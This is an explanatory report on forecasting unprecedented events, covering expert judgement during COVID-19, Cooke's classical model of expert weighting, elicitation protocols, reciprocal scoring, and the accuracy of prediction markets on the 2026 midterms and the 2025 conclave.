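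Each week the experts forecast how many cases officials would have reported by the end of that week. In the first four surveys, the middle estimate of their pooled forecast was 51% too low on average. In the other nine it was off by 2.5% on average, though errors in opposite directions can cancel in that average. The pooled forecast's 90% range contained the actual count all 13 times. A calibrated forecaster would do this about a quarter of the time, so it is weak evidence that the ranges were too wide.

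The narrower 80% ranges were too low just as the epidemic took off. In the survey of 16 and 17 March that Recchia and colleagues examined, the range for 22 March was 7,061 to 24,180 cases, but the count was 33,404. The range for 29 March was 10,500 to 81,500, but the count was 139,061, which exceeded the highest estimates of 15 of the 18 experts. Reported cases had quadrupled in a week, probably in part because testing was expanding.

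The experts did not know how many people were already infected either. In surveys from early March to late April, the pool's middle estimate was that tests had detected between 6% and 16% of infections. Models that other researchers fitted a year later suggest the share may have been as low as 0.1% at one stage.

The experts did better on the epidemic's eventual scale. On 16 March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, their pooled forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. The total was 336,802. A computer model that the federal government was using in late March predicted 81,000. But the pooled forecast's 90% range ran from 6,000 deaths to more than 500,000, and a range that wide would contain most plausible totals. The pooled ranges in four later surveys also contained the total, but all five surveys asked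 about the same outcome, so this is closer to one success than to five.

Recchia and colleagues asked similar questions in Britain in April 2020. They surveyed 140 experts, mostly statisticians, modellers and clinicians found through social media, and 2,086 members of the public. Each person gave an estimate and a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

| Total by 31 December 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts' ranges containing it | Public's ranges containing it |
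|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | about 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

The experts beat the public on every question, including the quarter of the public who scored best on a numeracy test, but none of their figures is near 75%. Part of the overconfidence may come from the survey asking for a single estimate before the range, which tends to keep the range close to the estimate. An individual expert's range is also naturally narrower than a pooled range, which includes the disagreements among experts.

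Experts overestimated Ebola in 2014 but underestimated COVID-19 in 2020. As with election polls, their past errors were a poor guide to whether the next estimate would be too high or too low.

### Human forecasters against models

Bosse and colleagues compared people's weekly forecasts for Germany and Poland from October 2020 to March 2021 with those of an ensemble of about five other teams' models. Volunteers, about half of whom called themselves experts, entered their forecasts on a website, and the researchers averaged them. They scored the forecasts with the weighted interval score, which is higher when the forecast range is wider or the outcome falls outside it. They divided each score by the ensemble's, so a result below 1 means the forecasts were better than the ensemble's.

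For cases two weeks ahead, the human forecasters scored 0.89, while one of the researchers' own models, which assumed a constant reproduction number, scored 1.40. For deaths, the human forecasters scored 1.26, worse than the ensemble. A plausible reason is that future cases depend on what people and governments do next, which forecasters may judge better by intuition than with a model. Deaths result from infections that have mostly already happened, so a model can calculate them.

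The result for human forecasters comes from few people. A typical forecast combined the predictions of six volunteers, most volunteers took part only once, and the only two who forecast every week had helped write the study. The disease had also been spreading for months by then. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* describes an earlier comparison in which people beat models on two American flu seasons but lost to them on the 2014–15 outbreak of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease largely new to the Americas. People may therefore do best on diseases they already know, which would be a serious limitation in a new epidemic. The evidence is mixed, though, because experts and models were about equally good at forecasting where Ebola would spread in the Democratic Republic of Congo, according to *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*.

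### Mpox in 2022

The mpox outbreak that began in May 2022 reached many countries where the disease had never circulated. *Real-time forecasting the trajectory of monkeypox outbreaks* (Bleichrodt, Dahal and colleagues, 2023) reports weekly forecasts published from July, made with sub-epidemic models, which add up several overlapping smaller epidemics. *Evaluating the forecasting performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks* (Bleichrodt, Luo and colleagues, 2024) compares 12 models on forecasts one to four weeks ahead for seven countries and the world. Sub-epidemic models did best in most places, and the best model was most often an unweighted ensemble of the two best-fitting ones. On average, sub-epidemic models improved on a standard statistical time-series model by more than 10% on every measure.

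We can learn little from this about the first weeks, because the models generally needed 11 weeks of data. The earliest forecasts therefore date from mid-July, when Brazil and Canada still had too few cases to fit some of the models. The later study also used case counts downloaded in August 2023, which may include corrections that a forecaster working in 2022 would not have had.

### How far ahead

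Forecasts one or two weeks ahead can work because most of the cases they cover are people who are already infected. Ebola takes about nine days on average to produce symptoms, and patients then need time to reach a hospital, so many of the people officials will count next week already have the virus. The forecaster only has to estimate their number. Later cases come from infections that have not happened yet. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* concentrates on forecasts one and two weeks ahead for a related reason, which is that new restrictions affect those weeks less.

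Forecasts three or four weeks ahead are usable only with wide ranges, preferably from an ensemble, and even forecasts one or two weeks ahead can be unreliable when cases are quadrupling weekly. No method discussed here reliably predicted the size of an epidemic three months or more ahead from its first weeks. Forecasters could give only a rough sense of scale, as the American experts did for deaths in March 2020, or a projection that depends on stated conditions.

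Asking for conditional projections in pairs can make them easier to check. McAndrew and Reich had experts forecast cases three to five weeks ahead in three states, once assuming that the state would loosen its restrictions and once assuming it would not. They then scored the forecast whose assumption was closer to what the state did. In Texas, which reopened shops, that forecast was off by 23% and the other by 54%. In Washington, which reopened only some counties, the errors were 5% and 76%.

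The method requires a clear rule for deciding which condition was met. Georgia had already begun to reopen when the experts made their forecasts, but McAndrew and Reich counted it as keeping its restrictions because it extended a stay-at-home order for people at high risk. The experts' error was 18% under this classification, but would have been 75% if Georgia had been classified as loosening its restrictions.

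## How are experts tested when the event they forecast has never happened?

The specialists who forecast Britain's COVID-19 toll in April 2020 gave ranges that were far too narrow, but their readers could not know that until the end of the year. An earlier test of the specialists might have warned them. Nobody has a record of forecasting an unprecedented event, but an analyst can quickly build a record for each expert on other questions from the same field and use it to check how well calibrated the expert is.

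The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s. It was first used in risk assessment for the European Space Agency, according to Aspinall's *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (2006). It is named after classical hypothesis testing, because the analyst treats each expert's probabilities as a hypothesis and checks how well the facts fit it.

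### Scoring an expert

The analyst first asks the experts seed questions. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. In a recent study for the CDC, one seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. For each question, an expert gives three numbers. She thinks the answer has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest.

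Her three marks divide the possible answers into four bands. If her probabilities are right, 5% of true answers will fall below her lowest mark, 45% in each of the two middle bands, and 5% above her highest mark. The analyst measures how far the real pattern departs from this with the relative information,

I = Σ s × ln(s/p),

where p is the share of answers that a band should contain, s is the share that it did contain, and the sum runs over the four bands. An empty band adds nothing. I is zero when the two patterns match and grows as they diverge.

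With N seed questions, the analyst calculates 2 × N × I and finds the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds that figure. This probability is the expert's calibration score, which is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

Suppose an expert answers 10 seed questions. Three true answers fall below her 5% mark, two in each middle band, and three above her 95% mark. Then

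I = 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = 1.075 − 0.324 = 0.75.

Multiplying by 20 gives 15. The chi-square variable exceeds 15 about 0.2% of the time, so her calibration score is about 0.002. Six of the ten answers fell outside her 90% ranges, when she should have expected one.

| True answers in the four bands | Relative information | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.04 | 0.83 |
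| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1, 9, 0 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.75 | 0.002 |

An expert can score badly even if her ranges contain every answer. If nine out of ten answers are just above her median estimate, she scores 0.02 because she consistently guesses too low.

### From scores to a combined forecast

An expert could earn a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score that rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the shortest interval that contains all the experts' marks and the true answer, and extends it by 10% on each side. The expert's information on that question is Σ p × ln(p/r), where p is the probability assigned to each band and r is the fraction of the interval that the band occupies. If the interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert with marks at 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one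 with marks at 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23. The analyst averages these scores over the seed questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score. Suppose the expert with the calibration score of 0.002 always gave the narrow ranges, and a colleague with a score of 0.83 always gave the wide ones. Their products are 0.002 and 0.19, so she gets about 1% of the weight and the colleague gets 99%. Her narrow ranges make her information score five times her colleague's, but her calibration score is more than 400 times lower.

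The analyst can also give no weight to experts who score below a cut-off, usually chosen so that the combined forecast scores best on the seed questions. This tends to leave one or two experts with almost all the weight. The combined forecast for the real question is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities.

Averaging experts' percentiles instead of their probabilities is a common mistake. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and very unlikely according to both. Averaging the probabilities spreads the forecast over 0 to 11. On the salmonella question, the average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged probabilities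 was close to the true answer, 200.

### Performance weights against equal weights

Most experts do badly on seed questions. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, recalculated the scores of 453 experts in 45 studies and found that 75% had a calibration score below 0.05. Giving less weight to the experts who score worst should therefore help, but only if seed scores reflect lasting skill. The alternative is to give every expert the same weight, which requires no seed questions.

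The first comparisons tested Cooke's method too leniently. They used the same seed questions and the same formula to set the weights and to judge them, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out. On that test, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies examined in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017).

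*Comment on Cooke's classical method* (Clemen, 2008) reports an out-of-sample test of the method. The decision analyst Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, set the weights from the rest, and scored the combined forecast on the removed question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win at least 9 studies 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended the test to 40.

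Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue that Clemen had raised, but argued that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. If one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%, they do equally well after five heads and five tails, so they get equal weights and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes a tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by 4 to 1, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. If the analyst removes a head instead, the forecast gives that head only 32%. The test therefore makes performance weighting look worse than it is, although the example also shows how much a single question can shift the weights.

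Colson and Cooke instead held back a fifth of the seed questions. In a study with 10 seed questions, they used eight to set the weights, scored the forecasts on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the two. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least that lopsided in favor of performance weights would be less than one in five million.

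Performance weights did better than equal weights because they produced narrower ranges. They roughly doubled the information score, which corresponds to ranges about half as wide. Calibration scores on the held-back questions averaged 0.54 with equal weights and 0.43 with performance weights, while a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. People who mainly worry about overconfidence therefore have little reason to prefer performance weights.

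The gain for single estimates was smaller. Cooke and colleagues compared several methods with simply averaging the experts' median estimates. The errors from simple averaging were 65% larger than those from performance weights and 46% larger than those from equally weighted probabilities. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and averaging their probabilities. Weighting by performance cut the error by only about a further 12%, and this comparison tested the weights on the same questions used to set them.

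Calleo simulated panels of eight experts, weighted them by their answers to 20 seed questions, and tested the weights on 40 new questions using a standard score that does not depend on Cooke's formula. Performance weights without a cut-off gave errors 14% to 19% lower than equal weights. With the usual optimised cut-off, errors were at best 6% lower and sometimes slightly higher. The cut-off can leave the forecast relying on one or two people, which loses most of the benefit because the best scorer on 20 questions is often partly lucky. An analyst who uses performance weights should probably leave out the cut-off.

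Results from other fields are mixed. In COVID-19 forecasting, performance weights improved a combination of computer models' forecasts of deaths but worsened a combination of human forecasts, according to *Chimeric forecasting* (2022). *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) reports no clear or consistent benefit from estimated weights in its economic examples. McAndrew and colleagues note in their review that earlier research generally found only marginal gains over equal weights.

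### Does skill on seed questions carry over?

All of these tests on real experts use performance on some seed questions to predict performance on others. Experts are needed mainly because nobody can observe the quantity of interest, so researchers can rarely check whether the people who do better on seed questions also estimate that quantity better.

Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts were just noise. For each of the 49 studies, they shuffled the panel's answers at random among invented experts 1,000 times. In 20 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of its shuffled versions. If experts differed only by chance, this would happen in two or three studies. The researchers estimate that about a fifth of the panels may have had no real differences in skill.

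This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others on a given set of seed questions, but weaker evidence about anything outside that set, because seed questions often resemble one another. In a study of political violence that Calleo examined, eight of the 21 seed questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. An expert who failed to foresee a worldwide surge would miss many of them and look consistently bad because of one mistaken belief, which might not matter for the real question.

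Calleo estimates that the 21 questions contained about as much information as 11 independent ones. In his simulations with related questions, the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, instead of the intended 5%. In the worked example, if the expert's 10 questions contained only as much information as five independent ones, the figure of 15 would fall to 7.5 and her calibration score would rise from 0.002 to 0.06.

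Bad experts can also pass when there are few seed questions. Suppose an expert's 90% ranges contain only 70% of answers. An analyst who asks her 10 independent questions and rejects her if four or more answers fall outside her ranges will catch her 35% of the time. With 20 questions and a cutoff of five or more, the chance is 76%. Calleo's 45 studies used between seven and 21 seed questions, with a median of 10. More questions would help, but *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) points out that they take up the experts' time.

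The subject of the seed questions matters too. In an experiment by Cooke and Louis Goossens, teachers at a technical training institution beat their students on technical questions but not on general knowledge, so general knowledge questions would not have identified the people with relevant expertise.

Even questions on the right subject may not resemble the event. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) describes a panel that answered seed questions about past changes in food prices and then forecast prices after Britain left the European Union. The seed questions tested whether experts gave realistic ranges for ordinary price changes, but not whether they understood the effects of leaving the EU, which no member state had done before. A habit such as giving ranges that are too narrow probably carries over to a new event better than knowledge does, but the studies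 do not separate the two.

### Forecasting a volcano

Experts on the Caribbean island of Montserrat used Cooke's method for forecasts whose outcomes later became known. Volcanologists had reason to want a formal procedure. In 1976 the authorities evacuated part of nearby Guadeloupe for months because of an eruption that never developed, and the scientists advising them quarrelled in public. Aspinall and a colleague proposed Cooke's method, also called the classical model, for such crises in 1994. Montserrat's Soufrière Hills volcano became active the next year after about 400 years of quiet.

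In an early round in March 1997, fifteen scientists expected the eruption to last another 2.4 years on average, with a range of up to about 50 years. Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Overview of the Eruption at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (1997) called the method experimental and warned that the average "should not be taken literally as a prediction". The warning was justified, since the volcano kept growing lava domes, with pauses, for many more years. In June 1997 a flow of hot gas and rock killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone.

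From that December, a panel regularly estimated the chances of events such as a large explosion or the collapse of the lava dome, usually for the following 12 months. Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, compared 110 of these probabilities with what happened. Of the 75 that concerned threats to life, 83% had a better Brier score than an "uninformed" baseline. If the baseline was 50%, the panel beat it whenever its probability was on the right side of 50%, which is easy for rare events. The comparison also did not include equal weighting of the experts, so it is better evidence for the panel's judgement than for Cooke's formula.

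The volcano killed nobody else in the period Aspinall and Wadge describe, up to 2014. They think later flows could easily have hurt people if officials had not updated the access restrictions, although they can rarely link a particular decision to the panel's advice.

Some questions concerned eruptions that the volcano had never had. In December 1997 the scientists considered an explosion 250 times the size of the largest so far. Montserrat had probably not had an eruption like that for 30,000 years. Worldwide, about 1,500 volcanoes together produce one eruption of that size every 25 years, a base rate of 1 in 37,500 per volcano per year. Many of the scientists thought that Montserrat's magma made such an eruption even less likely, but they did not call it impossible, since any volcano's first very large eruption is unprecedented. Seed questions can show whether events that an expert gives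 a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time, but it would take many thousands of them to check a probability of 1 in 37,500.

### Estimating, discussing and estimating again

Cooke's method is used to weight experts' answers. Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and colleagues developed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) in Australia to improve the answers themselves.

The experts first study the question and answer it privately. For a quantity, each gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and the probability that the true value lies within that range. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names. The experts then discuss why their answers differ, share evidence and clear up different readings of the question, but they do not have to agree. Each gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines these, usually with equal weights.

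When experts choose their own level of confidence, the analyst converts their ranges to the same level. Suppose an expert's best estimate is 100 and she is 60% sure that the answer is between 80 and 140. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies both distances from 100 by 90/60, which gives 70 to 160. This assumes that she judged her own confidence correctly, which seed questions can test too.

Aspinall cites a review which found that groups generally beat single experts, but that methods relying on interaction between the experts did worse than simple mathematical combination. IDEA is a compromise in which experts share information through discussion, then make a second estimate privately, and the estimates are combined mathematically.

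In a 2018 study, Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol by having 76 people, in eight groups, forecast 14 future events and measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and discussion improved both. People could observe the forecast outcomes within a short time, in an ecosystem that scientists monitor closely. Discussion might help less with an unprecedented event, because it can also lead a group to agree on a wrong answer.

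Burgman and colleagues had earlier found that experts largely agree on which of their peers will perform best, but that these rankings predict actual scores poorly. Reputation is therefore a bad substitute for seed questions.

### Questions that will not resolve for decades

Forecasters of events in 2100 will probably never receive a score, so organisers can't reward them for accuracy and they have little incentive to work hard. In 2021 Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another group's median forecast instead of the outcome.

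Two groups forecast the same question without contact, and each member is scored against the other group's median. If that median is 4%, a forecast of 10% has a squared error of (0.10 − 0.04)² = 0.0036. A forecaster who believes the other group is competent and hard-working should expect its median to be close to the truth, so her best strategy is to estimate the truth herself.

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for matching another group's forecasts. Researchers first tested it on questions that would resolve, so they could check the forecasts against outcomes. People rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for matching the outcome, and both were more accurate than people with no reward for accuracy. In a second study, separate groups of skilled forecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how many deaths various COVID-19 policies would prevent, which nobody can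 observe directly. The groups reached similar estimates.

The first result is encouraging because it shows that the incentive makes people try. The similar answers in the second study show only that the procedure is consistent, since two groups that read the same news and share assumptions will tend to agree even when they are wrong.

Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for accurately predicting another group's forecast, can reward shared mistakes. Almost everyone in Nicaragua expected Daniel Ortega to win the 1990 election, but he lost. If two groups of observers had each put his chances at 85%, their reciprocal scores would have been perfect, but their Brier scores would have been 0.72, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. Reciprocal scoring also discourages forecasters from using knowledge that others lack. A forecaster whose private evidence supports a probability of 10%,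 but who expects the other group to say 4% without that evidence, scores better by saying 4%.

The psychologist Dražen Prelec published a different approach, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. People earn points for accurate predictions and for giving answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If 30% of people say yes when the group's average prediction was 20%, each person who said yes earns ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41 points, for that answer. Each person who said no loses about 0.13 points, because 70% said no when the group had predicted 80%.

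The reasoning is that people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who sincerely believes yes will usually predict more yes answers than other people do, so she should expect yes to be the surprisingly common answer. In theory, answering honestly is therefore the best strategy if everyone else does the same.

Experiments suggest that the method makes people more candid. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec asked more than 2,000 psychologists about dubious research practices and told some of them that a truth-serum score would determine a donation to charity. In that group, 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others.

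Prelec and two colleagues later looked for correct answers by choosing those that were more common than the group predicted. For example, many people wrongly think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is not also know that others make this mistake, so "no" is more common than the group predicts. This method made about 21% fewer errors than taking the majority's answer. It works when a minority of people know the truth and understand why the others are mistaken. For an event decades away, there may be no such minority. The score would still reward people for reporting their real opinions, but those opinions could all be wrong.

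Other ways of combining opinions without known outcomes also depend on agreement. *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (Carvalho and Larson, 2012) describes a method in which each expert repeatedly revises their forecast toward the others, giving more weight to opinions close to their own. In the paper's example, three experts put an event at 90%, 5% and 20%. The simple average is 38%, but the method settles on 32% because the two lower forecasts are close to each other. If only the expert who said 90% understands the question, the method's forecast is worse than the average. Carvalho and Larson also note that forecasters with a reputation to protect may stay close to the expected consensus.

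Organisers can reduce the danger by choosing the comparison group for reciprocal scoring from people who have forecast well on questions that have already resolved. This gives the forecasters a better target, provided that skill on short-term questions carries over to questions about the distant future.

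## Do prediction markets work on events without precedent?

Unlike reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters before anyone knows the outcome, a prediction market pays them only afterwards, and only if they were right. A market can produce a forecast without polls or past cases. In September 2025, traders on Polymarket and Kalshi, the two biggest exchanges, put the chance that China would invade Taiwan by the end of the year at 6%, according to Fortune (2025). The People's Republic had never invaded Taiwan, so nobody could check that 6% against earlier cases. The only available record is how accurate past prices on other events were.

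### From a price to a probability

A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% expects to gain 10 cents by buying it for 30 cents. One who thinks the chance is 20% expects to gain 10 cents by buying "no" for 70 cents. Buying "yes" pushes its price up and buying "no" pushes it down until the two sides match.

A prediction market's price need not equal its traders' average opinion, as the economist Charles Manski pointed out in 2006. Suppose 100 traders stake $1 each. Thirty of them think the event has a 35% chance of happening, and seventy think it has a 5% chance. At a price of 30 cents, the thirty buy 100 "yes" contracts and the seventy buy 100 "no" contracts, so the market balances. The average opinion is 14%, less than half the price.

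Traders with private knowledge move the price because they can profit from what they know. If a campaign worker sees an unpublished poll that convinces her the chance is 60%, she expects to profit from every contract she can buy for less. Her buying raises the price even though nobody else has seen the poll. Traders decide their own weight by how much they stake, whereas in Cooke's method an analyst decides how much weight each expert gets. Traders who are often wrong gradually run out of money.

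This works only if some traders know something and have enough money to act on it. Google, Microsoft and the CIA have all tried internal markets, but these were all small, and more bettors make a market more accurate (Asterisk, 2026). Public markets can also depend on a few people. *Gambling on Democracy* (Anti-Corruption Data Collective, 2026) examined 7,466 markets on that year's congressional races and found that 1% of trading accounts controlled 68% of the volume. Reuters' *Prediction markets increasingly price in Democratic sweep as US midterm betting soars* (2026) reports that the same group found that fairly small bets can shift political markets, and that several candidates bet on their own races. Insiders may well make prices more accurate, though at other traders' expense.

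Traders also need to know exactly what they are betting on. A contract on an invasion of Taiwan has to specify whether a blockade or the seizure of a small island counts. If the rules are vague, the price is partly a forecast of how the exchange will interpret them.

### How accurate prices have been

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes for 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. The method converts each price p to its log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and then estimates

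log odds of the event = a + b × log odds of the price.

Calibration can be measured with the formula a + b × the log odds of the price, which estimates the log odds of the event. If a is 0 and b is 1, prices are well calibrated. If a is 0 and b is above 1, the true chances lie further from 50% than the prices do, so favourites are too cheap and long shots too expensive. For political contracts on Kalshi a week before settlement, b was 1.83. If a is 0, a price of 70 cents, which has log odds of 0.85, then corresponds to log odds of 1.55, or a chance of about 83%.

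The table applies Le's slopes for Kalshi to a price of 70 cents, leaving out the smaller correction a.

| Time before settlement | Politics | Sports | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 76% | 72% | 64% |
| One to two days | 78% | 71% | 69% |
| A week to a month | 83% | 74% | 73% |
| More than a month | 81% | 81% | 76% |

Prices were generally less reliable further from settlement. Averaged over all subjects and trade sizes, the slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. The correction is large for long shots. A political contract priced at 5 cents more than a month before settlement corresponds to a chance of about 0.6%. That figure is rough, because Le estimates that about half of the variation among the slopes is noise.

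In Kalshi's political markets, larger trades were less well calibrated. Trades of a single contract had a calibration slope of 1.19 and trades of more than 100 contracts had a slope of 1.74, where 1 is ideal. Le did not find this pattern reliably on Polymarket, and trade size made little difference in other subjects.

In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) measured the bias in 588 million Polymarket trades by calculating the return on contracts bought for less than 10 cents and held to settlement.

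| Subject | Return if every contract counts equally | Return if every dollar counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | −6% | −19% |
| Politics | −16% | −46% |
| Sports | +2% | +18% |
| Weather | −25% | +25% |

The −19% figure is very uncertain, with a 95% range from −47% to +8%. Long shots gained 4% when the researchers grouped related contracts and counted each event once. The bias is clear under both of the table's methods in only two subjects, politics and cryptocurrency. If political contracts priced at 5 cents paid out 2.7% of the time, buyers would lose 46%. Traders at every level of experience lost money, so inexperience doesn't explain the losses.

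A forecaster can't apply one correction for bias to every market. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites research that found the opposite of the usual bias towards overpricing long shots in some betting on American baseball and ice hockey. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) found that long shots in temperature markets were overpriced mainly well before settlement, while the larger error was in favourites during the last 12 hours. Choosing a correction therefore means deciding which past markets are comparable, which is hardest for an event unlike any that traders have priced before.

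### The midterms, where traders had polls

Traders bet more than $1.48 billion on the American midterms of November 2026, for which they had plenty of polls. Just before the vote, a contract on a Democratic majority in the Senate cost 76 cents on Polymarket and 75.5 cents on Kalshi. Silver Bulletin's model gave the Democrats an 82% chance of a majority, FiftyPlusOne's gave them 79% and The Economist's gave them about even odds. The Democrats won the Senate.

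Morris, grading his own model, reports that FiftyPlusOne's forecast of Senate control beat both markets on each of the 95 days from 1 August. All 95 comparisons concern the same outcome, and the model won them because it gave the Democrats a higher chance than the markets did every day. On individual House races, which provide more outcomes to test, the markets were slightly ahead for much of the summer.

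Outside comparisons were also mixed. A New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) found that markets did no better than forecasting models for most of the campaign, but did better near Election Day, as the polls became outdated. *Prediction markets vs. polls* (Williams, 2026) reports that markets beat late polls at predicting the winners of several key races, though unadjusted polls are easier to beat than a model that corrects them. Good Judgment's superforecasters did slightly better than Polymarket on Senate races.

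One of the markets' misses was Democrat Annie Andrews's Senate win in South Carolina, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Polymarket's election forecasts were about 98% accurate, but that figure means little without knowing how many of the races were close.

Single misses are just as hard to interpret. In August 2026 a Wisconsin candidate lost after Kalshi's traders had put the chance of a win at 95%. Fortune (2026) reported that one of Kalshi's founders replied, "5% is not 0%". She was right, but the same could be said after any miss. Checking the 95% requires counting the outcomes of many contracts with similar odds. News reports can't provide that count because they cover the surprises and not the many markets that went as expected.

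Traders in these markets were partly repeating the polls. In *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, Yglesias (2026) argued in September that market prices did not seem to add much to the polls. A study of Kalshi described by Fortune (2026) also found that the market's errors in forecasting American inflation and unemployment were almost equal to those of the Bloomberg consensus. The good record of prediction markets therefore comes largely from subjects where traders could read other people's forecasts, so it is a doubtful guide to events without such forecasts.

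### The conclave of May 2025

The conclave that elected Pope Leo XIV on 8 May 2025 gave traders much less information. Nobody polls the cardinals. They vote in seclusion and burn their ballots, and a cardinal who breaks the secrecy faces excommunication. Traders also had only 16 earlier elections since 1800 to learn from.

The conclave markets had money and a clear settlement rule, but they lacked informed traders. Bettors staked more than $30 million on Polymarket and $10.6 million on Kalshi, according to *In the Network of the Conclave* (Soda, Iorio and Rizzo, 2025). The cardinals, who knew most, were locked in the Sistine Chapel, and even they may not have known how the others would vote until the first ballots.

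The winner, the American cardinal Robert Prevost, was a long shot on both sites. Soda and colleagues record a price of 1.15% on Polymarket and less than 1% on Kalshi, while CNN (2025) puts his price on both sites between 1% and 2%. An even split among the 133 voting cardinals would have given each a 0.75% chance, so more than $40 million of betting had produced an estimate for Prevost that was close to an uninformed guess.

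Soda and colleagues, who work at Bocconi University in Milan, approached the conclave through the cardinals' connections. They used public records to map which cardinals sat together on Vatican bodies and who had consecrated whom as a bishop. Then they ranked the cardinals on three measures:

- Status is higher for a cardinal whose connections are themselves well connected. The calculation (eigenvector centrality) is a cousin of the one that made Google a household name, according to Scientific American's *The Math That Predicted the New Pope*.
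- Mediation power is how often a cardinal lies on the shortest path between two others.
- Coalition-building capacity combines how close-knit a cardinal's own group is, how many direct connections he has and how many other groups he reaches.

The table sets the rankings in the published paper beside Polymarket's prices for the four most expensive cardinals it lists and for Prevost.

| Cardinal | Polymarket price | Status | Mediation | Coalition-building |
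|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pietro Parolin | 25.5% | 3rd | 6th | 3rd |
| Luis Antonio Tagle | 19.65% | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Matteo Zuppi | 10.15% | 19th | 7th | 25th |
| Pierbattista Pizzaballa | 8.8% | 62nd | 83rd | 73rd |
| Robert Prevost | 1.15% | 1st | 2nd | 8th |

Prevost does much better here than in the market, but a reader who averaged the three rankings would have picked Tagle. The table comes from a fuller analysis that the researchers published after the election, when they knew who had won. Their first version, which the newspaper Corriere della Sera printed hours before the result, used only the senior figures in each Vatican body and listed the top five cardinals on each measure. Prevost came first for status but was missing from the other two lists. The researchers say the two versions broadly agree, but also that the coalition measure depends heavily on how the software divides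 the cardinals into groups.

The university's description also changed. Orlando's *In the Network of the Conclave* quotes Soda as saying before the vote, "We do not claim to predict the outcome". By October, *Network analysis identified Prevost as a Conclave frontrunner* (Soda and Rizzo, 2025) presented the method as better than the bookmakers. Orlando also reports that the model would have placed Pope Francis, elected in 2013, on the margins of the network. The model would therefore have had one success and one failure in the two most recent conclaves.

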